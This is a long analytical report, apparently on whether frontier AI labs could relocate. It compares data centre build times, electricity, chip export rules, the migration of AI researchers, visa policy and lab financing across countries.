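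The moderate tariff is 20% on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it.

Postponing $10 billion by a year at a discount rate of 6% costs about $566 million, close to the model's estimate of $543 million for a year's delay. The loss is much smaller than a year of sales, which would be worth around $2.4 billion, because the delayed data centre still makes those sales later and its owner also pays for the chips later. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the time value of money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe a compounding effect, in which a lab with early compute trains better models, wins customers and uses the better models to develop the next ones. The $543 million excludes this effect, so it probably greatly understates the harm of a late start for a lab in a close race.

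Electricity costs matter less than people often assume because they are small relative to the revenue from the chips. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 100 megawatts all year would cost about $66 million, less than 3% of the first full year's revenue. Construction wages and land matter even less. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, and Epoch AI estimates around 70%, so a country with low construction wages can save only on the rest. India ranks below the United States despite much lower construction costs, because its projects take longer.

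But the paper's own numbers don't fully support its claim that time "swamps every other factor". Doubling the electricity price costs four-fifths as much as a year's delay, and large industrial users in Germany or Britain can easily pay more than double the American price. Construction time clearly matters more than tariffs, climate and building costs, but its lead over electricity prices is smaller, at least for a data centre of this size.

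### Build times and the ranking

Time to power is the time from approval of a data centre to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count a project as approved once it has its main permits and a settled plan for getting electricity. They estimate 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany, with most of the other countries between two and three years. These estimates exclude the time spent beforehand on choosing a site and getting early permits, and the further year or so it takes to fill the building with working chips.

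The UAE comes first in the ranking, with a data centre worth 3.5% more than the American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. Small changes in speed rearrange the order:

- If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth.
- If they took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE.
- If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

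These jumps in rank look large partly because the countries' values are so close. A one-year delay cuts the American value by about 5.5% and drops the United States below Finland, Canada and India, so each of those three must start less than 5.5% behind it. The top five countries lie within about nine percentage points of one another. A 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to the data centre's value, nearly as much as the gap between first and fifth. On these figures, having to build in Canada instead of Texas would be a modest setback for a hyperscaler.

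The exact order is not very reliable. For the United States, the researchers averaged the times of 20 projects in Epoch AI's data and got 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for sites on the grid. They raised these to 18 and 30 because connection queues are lengthening and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. Both adjustments are sensible, but the five months they added are a judgement, and that is more than the UAE's two-month advantage over the United States. Their figure of 39 months for grid projects in India rests mainly on two data centres by one company, Colt. They say they have moderate to low confidence in their estimates outside the United States.

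Timelines can also differ more within a country than between countries. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running in little more than a year, and an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. The American estimate is for a welcoming state such as Texas, not California. In Britain, a grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere.

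### How far the model applies to a frontier lab

The largest problem is scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that 100 megawatts is no longer enough to train a frontier model. Abilene alone was running more than 200 megawatts by December 2025, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of that year. Many countries can find a spare 100 megawatts, but very few can find 5 gigawatts in one place, which is more than London uses on average. On-site gas turbines, the usual way to avoid waiting for a grid connection, work well for hundreds of megawatts but become difficult for gigawatts. The gap between good and bad hosts is therefore probably wider for frontier training than in the model.

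The model is also based on an unusually rich owner, such as Google or Amazon, for which a 6% discount rate is suitable. A younger lab that borrows heavily may need a return of 12%. At that rate, delaying the same sum by a year reduces its present value by nearly 11%, compared with less than 6% at the lower rate.

Other weaknesses could shift the results in either direction. Much of the relevant information is proprietary, so the researchers relied on public data, industry reports and interviews. They assume the same revenue in every country. When they checked cloud prices for an older type of chip, prices in most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher, which would improve its position. They don't know how fast chip rental prices will fall. They also assume that the owner can import the chips, which for some countries is the hardest part.

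### Electricity and opposition in the United States

The American lead in compute grew while power was fairly easy to find, but power is becoming harder to find. In 2023, a new source of electricity took an average of five years to connect to the American grid, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which convert electricity between high and low voltages, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, has sold its output through 2028, so generating power on site is no longer a quick alternative for everyone.

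Europe 2031 forecasts 370 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031, with a little under 70% of that, or roughly 255 gigawatts, in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the entire generating capacity of today's American grid at about 1,250 gigawatts, and cite an estimate that it gained only around 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. The country has since sped up, but to meet the forecast it would need to add five times that gain in about five years.

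Some of the shortage comes from grid connection rules rather than physical limits. Most American grid operators make a new power plant wait until they have upgraded the lines to carry its peak output. Texas connects the plant first and limits its output when the lines are full, so connection takes two or three years instead of the usual five to seven. Similarly, the International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres cut their demand on the grid 1% of the time. According to the think tank IFP, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced in April 2026 that it would act on connection rules for large users by the end of June.

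Local opposition may be harder to overcome. People near proposed sites worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and some fear that AI will take their jobs. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have all attracted data centres, have proposed bills to block new ones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some counties already ban new data centres, that statewide bans are advancing with support from both parties, and that some governors want to tax the electricity data centres use.

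So far, developers have responded to opposition in one state by building in another. This works as long as enough states stay open to construction, and it's a large part of why the United States builds quickly. A national ban looks unlikely, but in the model, a broad slowdown that added a year's delay would be enough to put four other countries ahead.

### Using compute in another country

A lab that cannot get enough power at home doesn't have to move. An engineer in London can send code and training data to a data centre in Texas, then start the training and monitor it from a laptop. Most of the data moves between chips inside the data centre. Once training starts, only instructions, progress reports and the finished weights have to cross the ocean, and a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a job that lasts for weeks.

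Distance matters more for inference than for training, because a customer is waiting for the answer. For most current uses the delay is too small to notice, though it could become a problem for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Laws are a bigger reason to run models near their users, since many countries require companies to process some kinds of data within their borders. Labs therefore have good reasons to spread inference around the world, but they can train models almost anywhere with enough electricity.

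When a lab uses chips remotely, several other parties can restrict its work. Suppose a lab in Toronto rents chips in a Microsoft data centre in Norway. The US government has power over Microsoft, and Microsoft itself can end the contract. Norway has power over the electricity, and it can also tax or inspect the site or demand access to data under its own laws. The lab controls only its code and the choice of what to train, and Canada, where the lab has its headquarters, has no direct control over the hardware.

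The host can exert power mainly by interrupting operations, which gives it leverage in a negotiation because the owner can't move the building and its grid connection elsewhere. But the lab has similar power over the host. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running there will fall behind if the lab stops updating it.

### The export rules for chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the AI diffusion rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exceptions gave some countries easier access to chips than others, partly based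 on their security ties with Washington. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, and makes two changes that matter for the location of compute.

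The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

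"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Even a 100-megawatt data centre holds tens of thousands of chips, and the limit applies to the combined total across linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the control also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving such a customer. Data centres that served one before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

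Advanced chips also now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks too many might end up in China. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores licence requirements for several older groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Canada, Japan, Australia and most of Europe are on neither list, though the Secretary of Commerce can add countries.

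This exemption lets an American lab put chips in Singapore with some paperwork. If the lab became a Singaporean company, its next shipment would need a licence. Under the present rule, moving to Britain or Canada would not create this requirement.

The remote-access control requires a licence rather than banning access, and the Bureau reviews applications case by case, so the outcome depends on the policy at the time. The Bureau had already changed how it reviews chip exports in January 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The November rule could change too, since it is open for public comment until January 2027. Policy has reversed often enough since 2022 that a lab planning a data centre for 2029 can't safely assume today's rules will still apply.

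### Data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

The Gulf has the most ambitious data centre plans outside the United States and China. According to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), it had only about 1 gigawatt of data centres built or under construction at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, are due in 2026. The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, and their rulers can order state-owned utilities to connect data centres before other customers.

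The Gulf countries' grids are small for such plans. Running all year, the whole Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5% of the electricity those countries generated in 2023. The same amount would be about 1% of US generation.

War has also made the region look less safe. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iran later threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive.

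Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran their model again with the war included. A short war that delayed construction by six months would leave a UAE data centre worth 1.7% less than an American one, instead of 3.5% more. A long war with a one-year delay would leave it worth 7.8% less, in sixth place. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because they assume that war insurance costs 0.5% or 1% of the building and equipment cost each year, whereas the paper also cites a wartime quote of $5 million for $100 million of cover, which is 5%. Owners might insure only part of a site, or the price may fall, but at a rate near 5%, insurance could matter more than the delay. Alexander still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI. The region still has energy and money, but the strikes make it a riskier place for a lab to keep a training site it can't do without.

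Europe, by contrast, is safe but slow. The European Union announced in early 2025 that it would support up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each. By that June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, but a year later nobody had started building one. Abilene, which received its first chips in June 2025, was running about 100,000 by December. In June 2026, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

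Some European governments have recognised that time is the problem. France has identified twelve sites that already have land permits, as well as four near power stations that could be connected to the grid almost immediately. Britain has created AI Growth Zones, which it hopes will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. Finland processes permits in parallel and has plenty of wind power. These measures should help more than subsidies, but they are recent, and it is not yet clear how quickly most of the sites will be ready.

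Asia and Australia have also planned more than they have built. As of June 2026, neither South Korea nor Australia had a publicly known major AI data centre in operation. Australia plans a gigawatt-scale project, but when it opens it will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. In South Korea, a power line from the east coast to Seoul is eight years late. India offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than $500 million for a 100-megawatt site. An operator would gain about as much by opening a year sooner, but Indian taxpayers bear the cost of the tax holiday. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand may find it harder to attract foreign labs now that only American companies can bring in chips there without a licence.

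### The security case for and against building abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should want more AI data centres in allied democracies. America's grid and local politics may prevent it from building everything at home, and spreading out the sites would keep one disaster from disabling them all. Allies that depend on American technology would also have less reason to turn to China. Otherwise, they argue, other countries will build without the United States, as France and the UAE have begun to do with a joint project of more than $30 billion. They are warier of the Gulf because of its ties to China, its interest in surveillance and the threat of war.

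One argument against building training sites outside the United States is that foreign intelligence services may find them easier to get at. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the result of billions of dollars of work. Brookings lists other risks: local courts could order a company to hand over data, the host country could use the site as leverage in a dispute, and the United States could end up having to defend it. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, but accepts that AI data centres are unlikely to become that concentrated.

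These arguments conflict less than they seem, because they mostly concern different places and kinds of work. Running an existing model in Finland for European customers adds little risk, and if the site fails, the lab can send the requests elsewhere. Training the next frontier model at a single site in Abu Dhabi exposes the weights, and the lab may have nowhere else to finish the run. A lab following the security advice would therefore spread its inference widely and keep its largest training runs at home or with a close ally. That would raise other countries' shares of compute without moving much frontier development.

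### How much compute depends on place

The price and quality of chips hardly vary between countries, and the rest of a data centre varies too little to decide where a lab works. In the Carnegie model, a mid-sized data centre is worth nearly as much in Canada as in the United States. Locations differ more in construction speed and in how much power is available at one site. A few American states and, in peacetime, the UAE have the advantage in both.

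Compute is also easier to use from afar than almost anything else a lab needs. A lab could move its headquarters and staff to another country and keep training in Texas. This wouldn't be a complete relocation by the strict definition, since the main compute would stay behind, but the lab could operate this way for years.

Rebuilding is the difficult part. Even in the United States, a new 100-megawatt data centre takes about two years to start and another year to fill. In Germany it takes four and a half years altogether. OpenAI would need nineteen such data centres to match the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. Renting existing ones in Europe wouldn't solve the problem. By Europe 2031's figures, the whole of Europe had only about 1.5 gigawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026, so OpenAI would have had less than before even if it had moved there and rented all of it.

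Governments can withhold compute at every stage, and the American government can do so more easily than any other. It can refuse licences for new chips or give orders to the American companies that own most of the existing ones, and it could use the same powers against a lab that tried to leave. The country hosting a data centre can cut off its electricity, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can each stop a step in chip production. A lab that moved abroad but kept its computers in Texas would avoid the long process of rebuilding its data centres, but it would still need the American government's permission to keep working.

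## Talent: where researchers work and what moves them

A lab that moved abroad could leave its computers in Texas, but it would have to bring its researchers or hire new ones. Researchers are harder to assign to a country than chips, because someone may grow up in India, earn a doctorate in Britain and work in California. When studies differ on which country leads in talent, it is often because they count researchers at different stages of their careers.

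### Where researchers come from and where they work

Few studies know a researcher's birthplace. Most use the country of the first university degree instead, which would make an Indian with a bachelor's degree from Stanford an American. The usual sample is the authors of papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, counted them for 2019 and 2022, and two groups have repeated the exercise for 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, traced about 40% of the conference's 25,677 authors from first degree to current employer. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers. The figures for 2019 below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

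| Conference year | Who counted | Authors counted | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | A small random sample | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | Almost 4,000 | 50% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | Over 10,000 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

Differences of a few percentage points mean little. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put the working shares at 28% for China and 42% for the United States, slightly different from the Carnegie figures. The larger 2025 count also relies on career histories that researchers enter themselves on the website that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*), and people who fill in a complete history may not be typical. But the random sample puts the two countries in the same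 order, so China's new lead among conference authors is probably real. NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of authors working in the United States probably rose while their share fell. China's lead therefore doesn't mean that researchers have been leaving America in large numbers.

It's less clear how well this lead reflects strength in frontier AI. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs that publish little. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 count and Peking University in the 2025 count, but the change may reflect Google's publishing habits as much as its staff. A count of NeurIPS authors can easily miss the few hundred people who matter most to a frontier lab.

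The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. By comparison, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. The GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff, which may explain some of the gap. A leaked list of researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China, so labs evidently differ a lot.

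The United States does better in broader counts, partly because they leave China out. Stanford HAI, using a database of AI authors and inventors outside China, counts 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. A lab that moved to London would therefore recruit from a local pool less than a sixth the size of the American one. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person, about 110 per 100,000 compared with 65 in the United States, but each has fewer than 10,000 in total.

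The American pool depends heavily on immigration. In the Carnegie figures, 13% of authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of those stayed to work there. Those who stayed make up just under 12% of all authors, but 34% of all authors work in the country, so about two-thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere. The same calculation for China gives only a few per cent.

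### Who stays and who goes home

Ma and Yang's best-known finding is that for every researcher with an American first degree working in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree were working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares researchers already in place, though some news reports took it as a count of people moving in each direction in 2025. It partly reflects China's much larger supply of graduates. After adjusting for that, a researcher with a Chinese first degree was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as one with an American first degree was to work in China.

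Established researchers seldom leave. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of a little over 2% a year. With only 100 people, the true six-year retention rate could plausibly be between 79% and 92%, but even at the low end nearly four in five stayed. Other data show retention gradually falling. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that over 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates.

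A few of the researchers who leave have a disproportionate effect. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the strongest open-weight models.

Fewer Chinese graduates now go abroad. According to The Economist, the share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Most of the rise came in the first three years, when the pandemic closed borders and the US government restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students, well before the visa disputes of 2025 and 2026. Pay may also have helped. In *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026), Ma says Chinese AI companies now offer compensation "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's.

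Arrivals in the United States also seem to have slowed. In the database that Stanford HAI uses, the net inflow of AI authors and inventors, averaged over twelve months, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Because this figure is arrivals minus departures, the fall may reflect more people leaving as well as fewer coming. The database also excludes talent in China, the largest supplier of talent to the United States, so it probably misses many moves. Even so, the trend fits the evidence on graduates. The United States is keeping most of its researchers but attracting fewer new ones, and the full effect will take years to appear in the conference counts.

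DeepSeek became one of China's best AI labs with the help of many researchers who had never worked or studied abroad. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, covers the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. American visa policy therefore did not directly control the careers of more than half of the 271. Among the researchers who had also been elsewhere, 70.3% ended up in China. That figure is a poor measure of how often Chinese researchers return, because a sample of people who wrote DeepSeek's papers leaves out most of those who stayed abroad.

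### Why researchers gather in a few places

Economists usually give three reasons why industries cluster: companies can hire from a shared pool of specialists, suppliers and investors set up nearby, and people who meet often share know-how. All three apply to AI. Papers describe the methods that worked, but seldom the ideas that failed or the early signs that an expensive training run is going wrong. People who have done the work take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

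Changing jobs is particularly easy in California, where the law voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can resign from one lab and start at another the same week without moving house. This mobility makes it hard for labs to keep secrets, but it also gives them a reason to stay in the city. British courts, by contrast, will enforce reasonable noncompete agreements, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year.

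Such advantages can last for decades. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues searched patents, job advertisements and companies' earnings calls for phrases linked to new technologies, then tracked where the related jobs appeared. They found that 56% of the most economically important technologies came from two American regions, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor. Hiring then took around 50 years to spread fully to other places. Highly skilled jobs spread most slowly, so the pioneering regions kept an advantage in them long after the technology had become ordinary.

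Published knowledge spreads much faster. Stanford HAI reports that most AI patents receive their first citation from another patent within two or three years. Chinese labs have needed less time than that to produce models close to the American frontier, but they are not a clear counterexample to the 50-year figure, because China already had large groups of researchers in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen who could use what others published. A country without such a group has the same papers but far fewer people who can use them to build a frontier model.

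Individual researchers can still start a new centre by moving. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes how a small group of researchers shaped early computer weather forecasting, which, like AI, needed a great deal of computation for its time. Students of the Japanese meteorologist Shigekata Syono emigrated to the United States, while Carl-Gustaf Rossby left America for Sweden, which began routine computer forecasts in 1954, before the Americans did. Sweden could do this because one computer was enough and a public institute could build it. A researcher who moved today to start a frontier AI centre would need several gigawatts of data centres, or permission to use someone else's.

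### London's new offices and Google's move to California

In 2026, American labs took a record amount of office space in London to reach the city's researchers, but Google moved the leadership of its AI work out of the city.

AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024, according to Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*. At a typical 100 square feet per desk, the 2026 space would hold around 5,600 people. Anthropic took room for 800, about four times its London staff at the time, and OpenAI opened its first permanent British office. "It's all about talent," said Mike Wiseman of British Land, though his company develops offices and has an interest in saying so. Some of the desks will go to people who sell AI rather than build it, but an American lab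 doesn't need hundreds of London desks just for sales, and Constantin reports that local start-ups now struggle to compete for staff.

Anthropic's new office is in the Knowledge Quarter, the area around King's Cross where Google DeepMind is based. The newcomers are going where DeepMind spent more than a decade hiring and training people, many of whom would rather change employer than country.

Google centralised its AI work in California to move faster. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) traces the problem to 2023, when Google merged its California lab, Google Brain, with DeepMind but left researchers on two continents. People familiar with the matter said this complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both sides. London is eight hours ahead of California, so its working day ends as California's begins. By August 2026, Google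 was months behind schedule with its strongest Gemini model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its new head of AI, had moved to California that year, as had Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project.

The two events are compatible, since Google did both. It concentrated decisions about Gemini in Mountain View while moving other teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross, where Demis Hassabis remains. Labs expand where researchers already live when they want to hire a few hundred more good ones, but they bring the people who run the main model together when coordination problems are slowing its development. Britain can therefore gain researchers and lose influence over frontier development in the same year.

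When a company centralises, some people leave instead of moving. David Silver raised $1.1 billion for his London start-up after leaving earlier in 2026, and Simon Bouton, who oversaw DeepMind's operations staff, was planning to join another London company. Location doesn't explain all of Google's departures, though. Jeff Dean, one of its best-known engineers, left to found a start-up, and others went to Anthropic and OpenAI to work at the frontier and share in their coming stock market listings.

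### Visas, fees and exit rules

American tech companies hire most of their foreign professionals on H-1B visas. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new visa for a worker from abroad. A federal judge ruled for 20 states and voided the fee in June 2026, CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. An appeals court refused to revive it in July.

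The administration then proposed charging a similar sum by regulation, $103,265 according to Stan, as Bier (2026) describes in *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H-1B Visas*. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in September the president renewed the original order, even though the courts had blocked it, and added further limits on hiring skilled foreigners.

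A frontier lab could afford the fee. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, so the fee would equal about two months of that researcher's use. It would hurt universities and young start-ups much more, where many future lab employees train. The uncertainty may do more damage than the fee itself, since a graduate student choosing where to spend five years can't know what the rules will be at the end.

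Nobody has yet measured how the fee has affected the supply of AI researchers. It took effect only in late September 2025, so it can't explain most of the fall in net inflow that Stanford HAI found. The latest conference counts can't show much of its effect either, because authors had submitted their papers in May 2025. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) adds that many of these researchers decided to study or work in America several years ago.

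China is trying to attract the people America discourages. Its K visa, available since October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates enter without a job offer. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also mentions lucrative research grants. So far, few foreigners have come. Efforts to bring back Chinese researchers look more successful. One scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries of over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. Returnees who spoke to the magazine cited the strong job market, interesting work and being near family, so many might have returned without a grant.

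Beijing also makes it harder to leave China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The News International reports that since 15 September 2026 China has also been able to impose exit restrictions on people who breach its export controls. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that the most prominent people may still be able to move, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. In Li's view, the tacit knowledge they carry would stop crossing borders.

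Europe struggles to keep its graduates. Only 60% of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degree there still worked there in 2025, compared with 77% for South Korea. The European Commission launched Choose Europe in May 2025, with €500 million over three years to attract researchers in all fields. Britain followed with a £54 million Global Talent Fund meant to bring in 60 to 80 people. Both schemes are too recent to judge, but they are small for a market in which Silver's start-up alone raised about fifteen times as much as the British fund.

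### What happens as AI does more of the research

If AI systems can do a researcher's job, a lab may need fewer people and more chips to run the systems. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It made the estimate in September using ratings from its own models. OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

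These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long as before, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

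Automation seems so far to have made good researchers more valuable. Someone who directs a team of agents can test more ideas in a week, so the choice of ideas matters more. The labs' hiring fits this. Anthropic leased London office space for four times its staff there in the months when Claude's share of its research was rising fastest. It would probably have leased less if it had expected to need few people soon.

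But automation already ties researchers more closely to compute. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or over half a million dollars in a working year. Moving that person to a country where the lab had little compute, or no permission to use its best model, would greatly reduce their output. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would harm a lab where AI leads half the research more than one where it only helps with coding.

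If the trend continues until a few dozen people can direct most of a lab's research, relocating the staff would become much easier. Visas and houses for 50 families are manageable to arrange, and a new location would be less likely to lack the necessary talent. The computers doing the rest of the work would matter more than they do now. A government assessing how firmly a lab is rooted in its territory should therefore expect talent to count for less over time and compute for more, although the labs' 2026 figures suggest that this shift has only begun.

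### Whether a lab could take its researchers along

Differences in pay for top researchers between the leading countries have narrowed, but the number a lab can hire still depends heavily on where it is. San Francisco and Beijing have far more people who have worked on frontier AI than almost anywhere else, and London comes closer to them than most cities do. A lab that moved to a country with few researchers would have to bring nearly all of its own.

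Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding in London, so distance must be tolerable for much of the work. Google's experience suggests that distance does more harm when a model's leaders are on different continents. A relocating lab could therefore leave some teams behind if it moved the core group together.

A small group can rebuild quickly. Moonshot went from its founding to some of the world's best open-weight models in about two years, in a city with many engineers and investors. Replacing an entire staff of thousands would take much longer, and some of their knowledge might be lost permanently. The largest unknown is how many people would follow a lab abroad, since no frontier lab has tried to move. Two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors working in America have probably changed country at least once, which suggests they would consider moving again. But they chose the United States, and rival labs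 there would offer them jobs as soon as the move became public.

Governments have less control over people than over chips. The United States can keep a foreign researcher out and limit what staff may work on or share abroad, but it can't easily stop an American engineer from taking a job in Toronto. The host country can make the move easier by issuing visas quickly, and most of the likely hosts would be glad to. A Chinese lab would have much more trouble moving its researchers abroad, because its government can stop them from leaving.

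## Capital: where the money comes from and whether it ties a lab down

Capital may tie a frontier lab to a location because very few financial markets can now supply the sums it needs, and much of the money comes from the same companies that rent it chips. Money still crosses borders more easily than chips or researchers do, and a lab that has already raised it can pay rent in Toronto as easily as in San Francisco.

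### Five ways to pay for a lab

Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. American law requires a detailed disclosure before such a sale, which Anthropic made in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Most labs first raise money by selling new shares privately to venture capital funds and later to larger investors, who cannot demand their money back. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, its cash would have covered almost six years of compute. A lab could take this money abroad unless a government froze its accounts first. Its investors would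 still own their shares, but they might refuse to buy more or pay less for new ones.

Hyperscalers also invest in labs, and get much of the money back as payment for compute. A large part of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI was credit on its own cloud service. Anthropic's partners buy its shares, and Anthropic separately commits to spending far more with them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms below, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the later spending figures. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic comes from a list of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

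| Partner | Recent share purchases | Further financing on offer | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion | Up to $20 billion, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | About $5 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps as compute capacity grows | $110.0 billion |
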